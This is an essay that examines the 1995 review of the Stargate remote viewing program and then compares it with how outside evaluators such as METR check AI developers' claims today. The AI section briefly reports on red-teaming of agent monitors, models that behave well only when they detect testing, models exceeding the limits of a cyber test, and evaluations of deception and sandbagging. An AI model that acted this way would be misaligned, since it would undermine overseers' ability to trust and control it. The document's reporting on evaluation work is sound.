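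When Hyman looked past the averages, he found inconsistent results. Video clips worked as targets in the Princeton experiments and still pictures did not, but the reverse was true in Experiment 1 at SAIC. Ganzfeld researchers got their best results when receivers judged their own sessions, while remote viewing researchers got theirs when someone else did the judging. The Edinburgh group, which Utts counted as an independent laboratory, had also worked under a subcontract from SAIC's program.

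For Hyman, a real anomaly is a precise deviation from what a theory predicts. Astronomers in the 19th century noticed that Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier recalculated the orbit, found that earlier mistakes explained part of the discrepancy, and used the precise deviation that remained to work out where an unknown planet should be. Another astronomer found Neptune close to that spot. Parapsychologists could not specify when their effect would appear, how large it would be or what would make it vary. They also had no experiment that a teacher could give a student knowing what the student would see, as a physics teacher can with a prism.

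Hyman also would not count the program's most striking intelligence sessions as proof. Utts had given some weight to one in which a viewer, allegedly told only that the target was a technical site in the United States, described a microwave generator and the angle of its beam. Hyman responded by citing David Marks and Richard Kammann, who had tried to repeat the SRI experiments. Their viewers' descriptions seemed to fit the sites uncannily well, and the judge, a distinguished professor, agreed, but Marks and Kammann then discovered that the judge had matched the descriptions to the wrong sites.

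### Utts's reply

Four days after Hyman finished his report, Utts (1995) answered three of his points in *Response to Ray Hyman's Report*. Hyman had claimed that parapsychologists keep discarding old evidence in favor of new. Utts replied that they build on old evidence, as when a critical study of the first ganzfeld experiments led to the automated ones. She added that all the money and labor spent on parapsychology since 1882 would at best equal what conventional psychology in the United States uses in less than two months.

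She replied to the complaint that the effect showed up only in statistics and lacked an explanation by saying that scientists often establish an effect first and explain it later. She answered the demand for an experiment that any student could repeat by citing the study that linked aspirin to fewer heart attacks. That study included more than 22,000 men, and with a tenth as many, the same benefit would not have been statistically significant. She thought the ganzfeld experiment would work just as reliably for anyone prepared to run several hundred sessions, and complained that she had never seen a skeptic try.

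The aspirin example is a good answer to Hyman's demand for a theory, because doctors can know that a drug works before they know how. Hyman set the bar too high when he wrote that even repeated success in independent laboratories would leave only "a possible anomaly" until somebody produced a positive theory of the paranormal.

The aspirin study gives less support to Utts's main conclusion. Its researchers gave people aspirin, so they knew what they were testing. SAIC's experimenters could not give psychic ability to one group and withhold it from another; they controlled the choice of target. If the judge's rankings match the randomly chosen targets more often than chance can explain, information about the targets has reached the judge. The statistics would be the same whether that information came through the viewer's mind, a careless remark, or a mark on a sheet of paper.

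Independent replication would have helped to separate these possibilities, and it would not have needed a huge number of sessions. With an effect size of 0.23, a laboratory that ran about 120 sessions would have had roughly an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and SAIC had run 200 in Experiment 1 alone.

### AIR's ruling

AIR had put four questions to the two experts, and its own staff, Mumford and colleagues, answered each one after reading the experts' exchange. The staff accepted that there was a statistically significant effect, since both experts did. The experts disagreed about whether the effect came from a paranormal ability, and AIR sided with Hyman that the experiments had not shown this. AIR also found that the research had failed to identify any mechanism. Finally, AIR thought that the weak and inconsistent effects, and the need to interpret descriptions subjectively,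 were reasons not to use remote viewing in intelligence work.

Hyman seemed to think that such an erratic effect was hardly worth pursuing. Utts replied that many real effects appear rarely and only under certain conditions. On this point AIR sided with Utts, agreeing that erratic results were no reason to stop studying an effect.

However, AIR reached its second answer without weighing all of Utts's argument. It saw its job as evaluating the government's program, so it deliberately set aside the ganzfeld results and other outside research. Those results were her main reply to the objection that all the evidence came from one laboratory. Considering them probably wouldn't have changed AIR's answer, because Utts herself said that no other laboratory had done a sound remote viewing experiment.

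### One judge for every session

AIR's main reason for doubting a paranormal cause was "monomethod bias", the risk that a result comes from the single method, judge or set of materials used throughout rather than from the thing studied. Most of the significant results came from the same viewers, target pictures, scoring procedure and judge. A small fault in any of these could have affected many experiments in the same way and made their results look consistent.

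The judge was apparently May, who ran the research program. Hyman wrote that, as he understood it, May had judged all the experiments in which viewers gave free descriptions, while Mumford and colleagues wrote only that the judge was "typically" the principal investigator. May's reason for judging was that he knew how each viewer expressed things. If a viewer tended to mention a bridge whenever the target was an object on water, for example, May could allow for that. Hyman objected that a judge should not even know who the viewer was, and that scientists would hesitate to accept a result that only one person could obtain.

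May's familiarity with the viewers could not have produced the results by itself. If the targets were random and nothing leaked, even a judge who badly wanted remote viewing to succeed would have given the targets an average rank of 3, because he would not have known which picture to favor. Having May as the only judge matters because any leak that reached him could have affected every experiment, and because there were no rankings from a second judge to compare with his.

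One of Utts's findings deserves more suspicion for this reason. The scores of the two experienced viewers who took part in the same four SAIC experiments rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect). If their talent were steady, their scores would probably not match so closely. Utts wrote that this might reflect the nature of the experiments, a fluke or a flaw in the method. Something about the experiments, not just the viewers, seems to have affected the scores, though it could have been harmless, such as easier targets.

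How much leakage would it take to produce SAIC's results? Suppose that in a fraction f of the sessions some ordinary clue tells the judge which picture is the target, and that in all the others the judge does no better than chance. The first group of sessions has a rank of 1 and the rest average 3, so:

average rank = f × 1 + (1 − f) × 3 = 3 − 2f

effect size = 2f / √2 = f × √2

For an effect size of 0.23, f must be 0.23/1.41, or about 0.163. A leak in one session out of six, 72 of the 445, would match SAIC's overall result without any psychic ability. So would weaker hints that moved the target up one place in a third of the sessions.

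Running more sessions would not expose such a leak. The z-score grows with the square root of the number of sessions wherever the information comes from, so a steady leak would look like stronger evidence of psychic ability as sessions accumulate. Utts's enormous odds against chance therefore don't rule out a leak.

The calculation is not evidence that anything leaked, and leaks in one session out of six would be a lot to go unnoticed. About 18 leaks in 200 sessions would be enough to explain Experiment 1, but Experiment 10 would need 35 in 90, which makes it the hardest of SAIC's results to explain by leakage.

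### Which experiments counted

The panel read about the whole program, but both experts concentrated on SAIC's ten experiments. Hyman explained that these were the most recent experiments and the only ones with adequate documentation, and that the reviewers had little time. Utts called them a "manageable yet varied set" and noted that May could supply whatever was missing from the written reports.

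Smith considered this a serious failure. He said the review left out two decades of research, including perhaps ten years of later work that Hyman had never seen. Hyman wrote in *Skeptical Inquirer* that he had received three large cartons of documents and "didn't have time" to go through them, and Smith asked how Hyman could then know that the older experiments were inadequate. Smith also thought it unfair that Hyman helped limit the review to ten experiments and then complained that ten were too few. Four of the ten did not involve remote viewing. Two looked for signs of psychic activity in brain recordings, one tested whether people react physically when a distant person watches them, and one had people guess between two choices on a computer.

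Accounts differ on how the panel chose the ten experiments. According to Smith, who relays May's account, somebody at AIR asked May for his ten best. May refused because a selection of successes would distort the picture, and he suggested another way to cover everything in the time available. AIR ignored the suggestion, and Hyman then persuaded the others in a conference call to take the ten latest. Mumford and colleagues wrote that AIR asked May to list the studies with the strongest evidence, and their bibliography marks the ones he listed. Taking the latest experiments, good and bad, was at least fairer than taking the best.

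Utts discussed SRI's results at length, so the review did not ignore the older research altogether. Giving those results more weight would also have changed less than Smith supposed. Adding SRI's 770 sessions to SAIC's 445 leaves the effect size at about 0.22 and raises z to about 7.5, but Hyman had already conceded that luck was not the explanation. The older work could have changed his mind only if it contained well-documented sessions with other judges and other targets, and someone would have had to open the cartons to find out.

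### Later checks on the experiments

Richard Wiseman, a psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire, and Julie Milton of the University of Edinburgh published the most detailed re-examination, *Experiment One of the SAIC Remote Viewing Program*, in 1999. Wiseman had wanted to repeat SAIC's work and chose Experiment 1 as a model because Utts had endorsed it in detail and because it was one of the few experiments SAIC had published in a refereed journal.

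In this experiment, five viewers did 40 sessions each from their homes in several states. Nevin Lantz, in Pennsylvania, looked at the target in half the sessions and left it in a sealed envelope in the others. After each session, the viewer faxed a description to Lantz, who then mailed the viewer the target. The original description went to SAIC in California for judging. May confirmed to Wiseman that he had been the judge.

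Wiseman and Milton asked whether anyone who knew a target could have handled the viewer's description before May saw it. Someone who knew the target might, for instance, smudge the relevant part of a drawing. According to the published article, the same staff member had chosen the targets and later prepared the descriptions for judging, and May at first confirmed this. After consulting colleagues, he sent Wiseman an account in which three people chose the targets and one of them prepared the descriptions, and then another in which different people did the two jobs. Finally, he interviewed the staff on videotape and produced a further account, in which the person who prepared the descriptions did not know the targets.

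May's memory of his own part changed too. He first said he had judged from the viewers' original sheets, which some viewers might still have had when the target arrived in the mail. Later he said he had used the faxes, which the viewers had sent before seeing the target.

If the last version is right, it removes both of those problems, but two others remain. The staff who knew the targets worked a few meters from May's office and saw him often. They had agreed not to discuss the experiment, but they could have dropped hints without realizing it. May also judged the sessions out of order, about ten at a time. Suppose a viewer learns after one session that the target was a waterfall, and then includes a waterfall in the next day's drawing. A judge who sees the later drawing first may favor the waterfall when ranking the earlier session, and so score a hit.

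Very little leakage could have changed the conclusion of Experiment 1. Over its 200 sessions, the ranks added up to 35 places better than chance. Without three of those places, the overall result would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The result for the photographs alone, which accounted for all the success, would lose significance if twelve places were removed.

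Wiseman and Milton wrote that the experiment was not badly conducted by the standards of the field, and that it attracted such scrutiny because others had made strong public claims for it. They had no evidence that either kind of leak had occurred.

May published a rebuttal, which Wiseman and Milton answered point by point. By their account, he repeated the argument that a leak should have helped with video clips as much as with photographs. They replied that staff who opened the returned mail would have seen the photographs but not the contents of unlabeled videotapes. Their explanation is possible, but they devised it after the fact. May also cited research suggesting that people in such experiments do not pick up accidental clues. In one of those studies, however, 5 of the 96 participants used the clues and were right 89 percent of the time, when chance would have given 50 percent.

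May's best argument was that a second experiment, apparently the one Utts numbered 10, had used a substantially different procedure and confirmed predictions from the first. Wiseman and Milton answered that its published description was brief and did not rule out leaks, and that nobody had yet examined it in as much detail as the first. Outsiders had therefore looked most closely at an experiment with a weak result, rather than the one that contributed most to the case for remote viewing.

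The exchange weakened the review more than the experiment. Utts had relied on May for details that SAIC had not written down, and May changed some of them when Wiseman asked again. For example, May had told Utts that Lantz had no contact with the judge during the experiment, but told Wiseman that the two met about three times a year. May seems to have tried hard to get the facts right, but nobody could reconstruct a four-year-old experiment from memory, and a reviewer who checks safeguards by asking the experimenter can be no more accurate than the experimenter's memory.

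Escolà‐Gascón, Houran and colleagues (2023) also collected new data for *Follow‐up on the U.S. Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) remote viewing experiments*. They aimed to replicate the original findings statistically and to test whether emotional intelligence and intuitive thinking might explain them. Their study was quasi-experimental, meaning that they did not assign people to groups entirely at random. Such a study cannot show how information reached the judge at SAIC thirty years earlier, whatever it finds about remote viewing in general.

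Rejudging the old sessions might have done that. Hyman proposed that the first step, before any new experiment, should be to see whether independent judges who did not know the targets could still match the original descriptions to the pictures. He reported that Utts agreed, and in her reply she broadly accepted his account of where they agreed. It is not clear that anyone ever did the rejudging. Wiseman and Milton, writing more than two years after the review, discussed it only as a possibility and did not mention any such test in their answer to May.

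Simply rejudging the drawings would have removed hints that reached May in the office, but not marks on the sheets or traces of earlier targets in later drawings. Two referees of Wiseman and Milton's article therefore suggested that somebody who did not know the targets copy the drawings onto clean paper, and that new judges then rank them in the original order. With 445 sessions, even half of the original effect would have given a statistically significant z of about 2.4, so judges with only part of May's skill should have found an effect. If they had not, May could have replied that they did not know the viewers as he did, but this would have been a weaker defense with so many sessions.

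## Why was the program ended although its results beat chance?

The CIA ended the program without waiting for anyone to rejudge the old sessions. It had asked AIR to assess scientific validity and usefulness separately, and a finding that the program was not useful would be enough to end it. In its briefing slides, the CIA described AIR's task as assessing usefulness "regardless of scientific validity".

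### A real effect and a useful one

An effect as small as SAIC's could beat chance and still be of little use to an analyst. Suppose SAIC's viewers truly perceived the target in about one session in six and the judge guessed in the rest, which would produce SAIC's average result. The judge's first choice among five pictures would then be right about 33 percent of the time (16 percent from the good sessions, plus a fifth of the other 84 percent), against 20 percent by luck. That difference is easy to detect over hundreds of sessions. But an analyst who relied on a single session would be wrong about two times in three, and could not tell the good sessions from the bad.

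Raising the chance of a correct choice from 20 to 33 percent would help a search team that had five equally likely places to look and time for only one. But the team would need the list of places first, and agencies usually came to the viewers without one. AIR therefore could not tell from the laboratory statistics whether remote viewing was useful, and had to find out how it had worked in practice.

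The scientific question was harder to separate from the question of usefulness than the CIA's instructions implied. Mumford and colleagues noted that analysts would discount a source they did not believe in, and that customers wanted official recognition of remote viewing before they would use it routinely. So doubts about the science also made the intelligence less useful.

### From the laboratory to the field

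AIR first used the research literature to check whether the conditions of the successful experiments also existed in intelligence work. Distance did not seem to matter, which favored the program, but most of the other comparisons went against it.

Many researchers thought viewers needed to learn the right answer after each session. Under one theory, viewers looked into their own future and saw the moment when someone showed them the target. But an agency that asks about a hidden foreign site usually has no answer to show them. The program's manager did pass customers' ratings back to the viewers, but a rating is a poor substitute for seeing the target.

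Agencies also wanted specific facts. When researchers scored descriptions by whether they correctly mentioned particular kinds of object, the effects were weak or insignificant. The laboratory's judge had worked with the same viewers and pictures for years, while an analyst at a customer agency had no such practice. Nobody had measured whether two analysts would interpret the same description the same way.

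AIR's argument about types of target was less convincing. AIR concluded that remote viewing would work poorly on varied, unfamiliar targets in the real world, because SAIC had found that photographs worked as targets but video clips did not. Another analysis by the same laboratory had found the opposite. AIR counted that against the program too, arguing that it would restrict remote viewing to complex targets that needed only loose descriptions. These conflicting findings are a good reason to distrust predictions about real-world use, including AIR's.

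### What the customers said

AIR's second source was interviews in July and August 1995 with the program's customers, who answered 12 standard questions. AIR counted seven customers, but four apparently belonged to one group, which looked for missing military personnel and had used remote viewing only in trial runs. According to the CIA's slides, the program's manager had been free to name the most favorable users, so the choice of interviewees should have helped the program.

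An Army counterintelligence unit ordered four viewings in a row about a suspected spy and gave the viewers a little more information each time, at one point including the suspect's name. The viewers never mentioned the large money transfers that the unit already knew about and thought would be foremost in the suspect's mind. In one of its trials, the missing-personnel group sent a colleague to a park near its office and asked three viewers for the colleague's map coordinates. All three got them wrong, though one gave coordinates for another park nearby and described features such as trash cans and wooden steps.

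The customer with the most favorable view of the program managed analysts at a task force against drug smuggling. He found the viewings useful for identifying people and their roles in criminal organizations, but not for finding things on a ship. He didn't realize that the viewers knew his task force was asking. Anyone who knew that could guess that a name on the list belonged to a drug trafficker.

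AIR concluded from these interviews that no customer had ever used remote viewing to guide an operation, but the evidence doesn't quite support "ever". The drug task force's manager recalled that some of the viewers' information had gone into "target packages" for agents in the field, and nobody had kept track of what the agents did with it. In its slides, the CIA limits the claim to the cases that AIR analyzed.

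AIR interviewed the three viewers together. They agreed that agencies tended to ask for the wrong things, such as what a particular person was doing or exactly where an object was. They used different methods, and one relied on channeling and automatic writing. Stargate's manager knew of no viewing that had been the main basis for a decision. He suggested moving the program out of the intelligence agencies to the Justice Department or the National Science Foundation, and hiring viewers by contract when an agency needed them.

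### Who carried out the interviews?

AIR and the CIA gave different accounts of who interviewed the customers. According to AIR, one of its two psychologists conducted the interviews, a retired intelligence officer took notes, and a CIA representative attended when necessary. But according to a CIA memo of August 17, ORD interviewed the customers and AIR interviewed only the viewers and the manager. In the CIA's *Request Star Gate Personnel Interviews* (1995), ORD forwarded AIR's request for the viewer and manager interviews to the DIA on July 5.

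The interview dates largely resolve the conflict. AIR printed its own reports of three customer interviews, from July 7, July 26 and August 3. Appendix D of AIR's report analyzes the customers' ratings and contains separate accounts of four interviews. Three of these accounts have the same dates and describe the same cases as AIR's own reports. The fourth, from July 14, matches the CIA's *Star Gate Operational User Interview* (1995) almost word for word, and that document is headed "Note taker report".

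So the note-taker very probably wrote Appendix D. He also seems to have been the CIA contractor who later helped write AIR's report, since Appendix D closely fits the study of customers' ratings that the contractor delivered to the CIA on August 7. AIR's psychologist probably asked the questions while the contractor wrote down the answers, and each organization counted the interviews as its own. The July 14 meeting may be an exception, because AIR printed no report of it. But AIR's three reports cover only six customers, so its total of seven seems to include someone from that meeting.

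The version of the ratings analysis that AIR printed cites an interview from August 3, two months after AIR signed its contract, so it cannot have been "prepared prior to the current evaluation", as AIR said. That description may fit an earlier draft, the CIA's *Summary Report Star Gate Operational Tasking and Evaluation*. The draft must predate the interviews, because the contractor who wrote it did not yet know why one customer's scores were so low. He had already concluded that nobody could readily discern the value of remote viewing to the agencies. In the final version he described the interviews as "strong confirmation". He had taken the notes himself, so the confirmation was weaker than AIR's readers might have supposed, although AIR's own reports of three of the interviews agree with his.

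### Reports changed to fit the facts

The viewers admitted that they sometimes changed their reports to match what they already knew about a target, even when they had "seen" something different. They also said that earlier program managers had edited reports. AIR's conclusions attribute this admission to "project managers" too, but its notes of the interview with the last manager contain no such admission.

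AIR accepted that correcting a report against known facts is sensible in ordinary intelligence work, but the practice makes remote viewing impossible to judge. If a viewer knows that a suspect is a smuggler and adds ships to the report, the customer may mark the ships as accurate, and nobody can later tell whether the viewer perceived them or added them from prior knowledge. Editing could also have hurt the program. The viewers worried that managers had removed details that might have proved significant.

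AIR then questioned the program's famous successes because it suspected that the viewers in some of them had more background information than people supposed. The three viewers were weak sources for this suspicion because, although they had worked in the program for at least five years, AIR did not report that any of them had seen the sessions of the 1970s. AIR also mentioned "subsequent investigations" of the famous cases but did not identify them.

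### How customers rated the reports

AIR's third source was the customers' scores on the program's rating forms. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Star Gate Project (95-291-0)* is a May 1995 letter in which the program office asked a drug task force in Alameda, California, to complete and return one of these forms. Nearly all the ratings in AIR's report came from tasks done in 1994, before the CIA had any reason to influence them, so they are better evidence than the interviews.

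Appendix D covers forty tasks, though AIR described them as forty rated viewings. Two or three viewers had worked on most of the tasks. Customers gave 99 scores for accuracy, from 1 ("yes, true") to 6 ("unsure"), which averaged 3.0 ("possibly true"). They gave 100 scores for value, from 1 ("major significance") to 5 ("no value"), which averaged 3.5.

| Customer | Subject of the tasks | Accuracy scores | Average accuracy | Average value |
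|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA staff | North Korean forces and leaders | 14 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Missing-personnel group | Places a colleague visited | 14 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Drug task force run by a believer | People, places, ships | 48 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Drug task force with skeptical staff | Meetings, people, ships | 14 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Army counterintelligence | A suspected spy | 9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| All | | 99 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

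The value scores look better when read with the definitions in the DIA's manual. A score of 3 meant that a report added to or confirmed what the agency knew, and the manual put most of the Defense Department's reporting from human sources in that class. About half of the remote viewing scores were 3 or better. Taken at face value, this suggests that the program had some value, since the viewers did as well as an ordinary human source about half the time.

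But about three-quarters of those better scores came from two customers whose ratings were generous for other reasons. In the missing-personnel group, the person who had visited a place also rated the descriptions of it. All four members agreed that someone who had not been there would have given lower scores. At one drug task force, the manager who believed in psychic powers had the final say on ratings. The other task force had similar targets but skeptical evaluators, and its accuracy scores were more than a point worse.

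Vague descriptions made generous scoring easy. One viewer, whose site was a prison, described a crowded place with casually dressed people and "lots of animals". The evaluator noted that one prisoner had been feeding a cat and conceded that there were not many animals, but gave the report a perfect 1 for accuracy. The contractor found reasons to doubt nine of the 13 perfect scores. Five of them concerned subjects that were in the news at the time.

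Two evaluators apparently scored the same three reports, months apart. The first gave them 3, 2 and 1 for accuracy and the second gave them 1, 2 and 2, so the report the first evaluator thought worst was the one the second thought best. One case proves little, but the ratings contain no other direct check on whether customers agreed with each other.

The ratings also lacked the laboratory's best safeguard, the use of decoys. A judge at SAIC had to pick the target from among them, while a customer looked for resemblances between one report and one target. AIR suspected that a perceptive analyst with the same background information could have done as well as the viewers. It may have been right, but nobody had asked such an analyst to try. The contractor suggested testing the viewers on questions whose answers the agencies already knew, with several evaluators for each task. With such controls,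 the ratings might have shown whether the viewers knew anything they could not have guessed.

### The customers AIR did not hear

The program's supporters objected that AIR had heard only from recent users and had left out the people behind the earlier claimed successes. AIR explained in its report that it wanted current information that time had not distorted and that it could check against documents and in follow-up interviews. It acknowledged that speaking to people from the 1970s would have been desirable, but thought they would have forgotten too much.

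This is a fair reason for not relying on twenty-year-old memories, but a poor one for not reading the CIA's 43 boxes of twenty-year-old files. The program had received more than 200 tasks since 1986, and the numerical ratings covered about a fifth of them. The ratings did not cover eight tasks from 1993 on tunnels in North Korea. The customer had written a largely complimentary evaluation of those eight, though the contractor thought it vague and full of hedges.

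He also pointed out that nobody had compared some of the viewers' predictions with what happened, although this was possible by 1995. Some viewers had tried to predict events in the Middle East between October 1990 and January 1991, and others had made predictions about North Korea. The contractor left the comparison for a later study, "if any sponsor is interested". A good record of prediction would have been much harder to explain away than a vague description that a customer liked.

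Of the recent customers who rated the reports, only the DIA staff who had asked about North Korea were never interviewed, although they gave the highest accuracy scores of all. Neither AIR nor the contractor explained why. AIR should have interviewed them, even though their answers might not have helped the program. They rated the reports as much more accurate than valuable, and newspapers had covered the same subjects heavily.

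Hearing from more people could have shown that remote viewing was occasionally useful, but it would have been less likely to show that an agency could depend on it. All three viewers had nearly the same average accuracy ratings, so the program could not improve its results simply by using its best viewer. Viewers often gave conflicting reports on the same target, and an analyst in 1995 could not have used a few successes from the 1970s to decide which report to believe.

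### The decision of September 1995

ORD's director sent the agency's recommendation to the CIA's executive director in a memo dated September 27, two days before AIR finished its report. The memo proposed ending remote viewing operations and research in the intelligence agencies and spending nothing more on studying similar foreign work. The CIA would then review the program's files for release.

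The director described the review by the American Institutes for Research (AIR) as complete and quoted it in support of both closures. The quotation about the research contains the phrase "sources or origins", which appears in AIR's September 22 draft but not in the final report, so the CIA's Office of Research and Development had written its recommendation from the draft. The later wording changes would not have altered the recommendation.

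The CIA closely followed AIR's conclusion about operations. AIR had written that continued support was "not justified" because customers could not act on the information.

The CIA went further than its reviewers on research. AIR had concluded that more laboratory work within the program would require "a significant change in focus and methods", which left room for a redesigned program, perhaps starting with independent judges. In its slides, the CIA turned this into a conclusion that future research should not take place in the intelligence agencies at all. The CIA's *Proposed Star Gate Management Strategy*, which accompanied the memo, gave its own reason: twenty years of government-funded research had failed to prove that remote viewing was real. It added that research could continue in public.

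AIR had not examined the third part of the program, the study of foreign work. The CIA assessed that part using a new report on Russian parapsychology, which Stargate's own officers had largely written while on loan from the DIA. The CIA's analysts saw no credible sign that the Russian research added much to the threat from Russia.

The CIA estimated that preparing the files for release would take four person-years of work plus $400,000 in each of two years. By the time the agency published AIR's report in November, the government no longer sponsored remote viewing.

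### Did the review end the program?

Little of the program remained by September. Research and operations had both stopped before AIR signed its contract, and the DIA had told the CIA in mid-May that it would reassign the staff because the review would not be finished by July 1. ORD had proposed in May to refuse the program without a review.

The CIA's *Draft of Presentation on Star Gate Program* (1995), slides for a briefing to Congress, shows how far the decision had advanced by June 20. This was more than two weeks before the first customer interview and a month before AIR's panel met. The unnamed author recommended closing the in-house viewing service because of its "marginal current value" and a shrinking budget. Agencies that still wanted viewings could pay outside contractors. On research, the author proposed waiting for the panel, but added that even if it favored more research, the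 intelligence agencies would have no good reason to sponsor it.

The CIA therefore already wanted to end Stargate before AIR's review, and that wish was based partly on evidence. In April the CIA had begun its own study of the ratings given by the program's customers, and in ORD's memo of June 7 the director cited those ratings among the reasons for not moving the viewers to the CIA at that time. AIR later relied on the same ratings, which is partly why it and the CIA reached the same conclusion about the program's usefulness.

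May wrote that the necessities of the Cold War, rather than academic curiosity, had driven the program. By 1995 the Cold War was over, and neither the DIA nor the CIA wanted the program. Cost explains little of the decision to end it. May later called the program's whole cost "almost round-off error" by the standards of military and intelligence spending.

The review mattered because Congress was the obstacle to ending Stargate. Congress had ordered the program's transfer to the CIA, and its staff had agreed with the CIA that the plan for Stargate would follow AIR's findings closely. A negative report allowed the CIA to decline the program without appearing to defy the senators who had kept it going. If AIR had found customers who regularly acted on viewings and benefited, the CIA would have had trouble closing the operations.

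Such a finding probably would not have saved the research. The June slides rejected sponsorship by the intelligence agencies regardless of what the panel advised, and the CIA then turned AIR's conditional advice into a flat refusal. The review gave good grounds for closing an intelligence service whose customers could not use its product. It gave weaker grounds for ending the laboratory work, because Utts and Hyman had agreed on an inexpensive next step, which was to have new judges rank the old descriptions. The CIA closed the program without taking that step.

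## Who checks AI developers' claims from outside today?

Congress ordered the 1995 review, and the CIA hired outsiders to judge experiments that other people had run. AI developers mostly decide for themselves which outsiders may examine their systems and how much they may see. Outsiders may want to check a capability claim (a developer's statement that its AI system can do something) or a safety result (a finding that the system does not do something harmful or that a safeguard works), but often only the developer has the evidence.

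### The evaluators

METR, an American nonprofit, publishes unusually detailed accounts of its dealings with developers. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and took its current name in December 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of AI models since March 2023. Developers took part in 12, and METR did the other three alone. Those three were on Chinese models (DeepSeek and Qwen) that anyone can download, so METR didn't need the companies' permission. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free use of developers' models.

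METR's work also goes beyond testing models. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model deceives people or deliberately underperforms in tests. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture.

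Two government institutes also test models: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. OpenAI gave both early access to its o3 model, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The American institute tested the model's cyber and biological capabilities, and the British one tested its chemical capabilities, among others. METR, Apollo and the security company Pattern Labs also received early versions. OpenAI wrote that it "granted" this access, which no US or UK law required.

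### What outsiders may see

Most outside testers, like any customer, can only use the released product and read what the developer has published. This is enough to show that a product can do something, but it is weak evidence that the product can't. For example, a refusal may show only that a safeguard worked. These testers also start late, because developers use their best models internally first. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic's staff had for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

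Some testers therefore get a model before release, or a version with weaker safeguards, to measure what it can do when it does not refuse. Such testing also carries a risk. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended limits of a cyber test.

Evaluators may also read a model's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working toward an answer. The traces can reveal when a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. METR and Apollo have had this access in their evaluations of OpenAI models since GPT-5, released in August 2025.

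Internal documents and conversations with staff are harder to get. Without them, an evaluator can test a model but can't find out how the company monitors it, what has already gone wrong, or whether the company ran other tests without disclosing the results.

### Three sets of terms

Three of METR's engagements in 2026 show how much the terms can vary.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the first, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and then wrote the public report after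 the companies had decided which non-public facts it could disclose.

All the companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, but none had the right to approve it. Until a company approved the use of its information, however, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore cannot know whether another developer joined and then dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

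In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, under a standard nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the tests and new answers to some of the questions from the pilot. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

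The third engagement went furthest. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. They have desks and computers at the company and can use its internal tools, but Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

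Two publications a few weeks apart show the difference the new terms made. Anthropic writes periodic risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes still worked under the old terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and read only the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

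METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, looked much more deeply at how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning, a finding that a company with a veto over its reviewers might have been tempted to block.

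The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that Anthropic kept the power to redact evidence in exchange. METR could state its main conclusions freely, including that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding that ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) put in its headline summary. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it did so.

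Over the year, the trend, at least at Anthropic, was from a company veto over the review toward a veto over the evidence. Readers can now learn that a reviewer disagrees with the company, which is a real gain, but the change helps them less in judging which of the two is right.

Such reviews can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) released two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report and explained how they differed. It expected Anthropic to make the revisions to the public report that the second version anticipated.

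### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones) that confirm or add evidence to claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. Under this definition, outsiders examine the model rather than the company.

In May 2026 the company followed this with practical advice, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Much of it concerns the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of a long task and lets it try again after a mistake. The same model may finish a job with one harness and fail with another, so an evaluator must choose the harness to suit the claim:

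| What the evaluator wants to show | How to set up the test |
|---|---|
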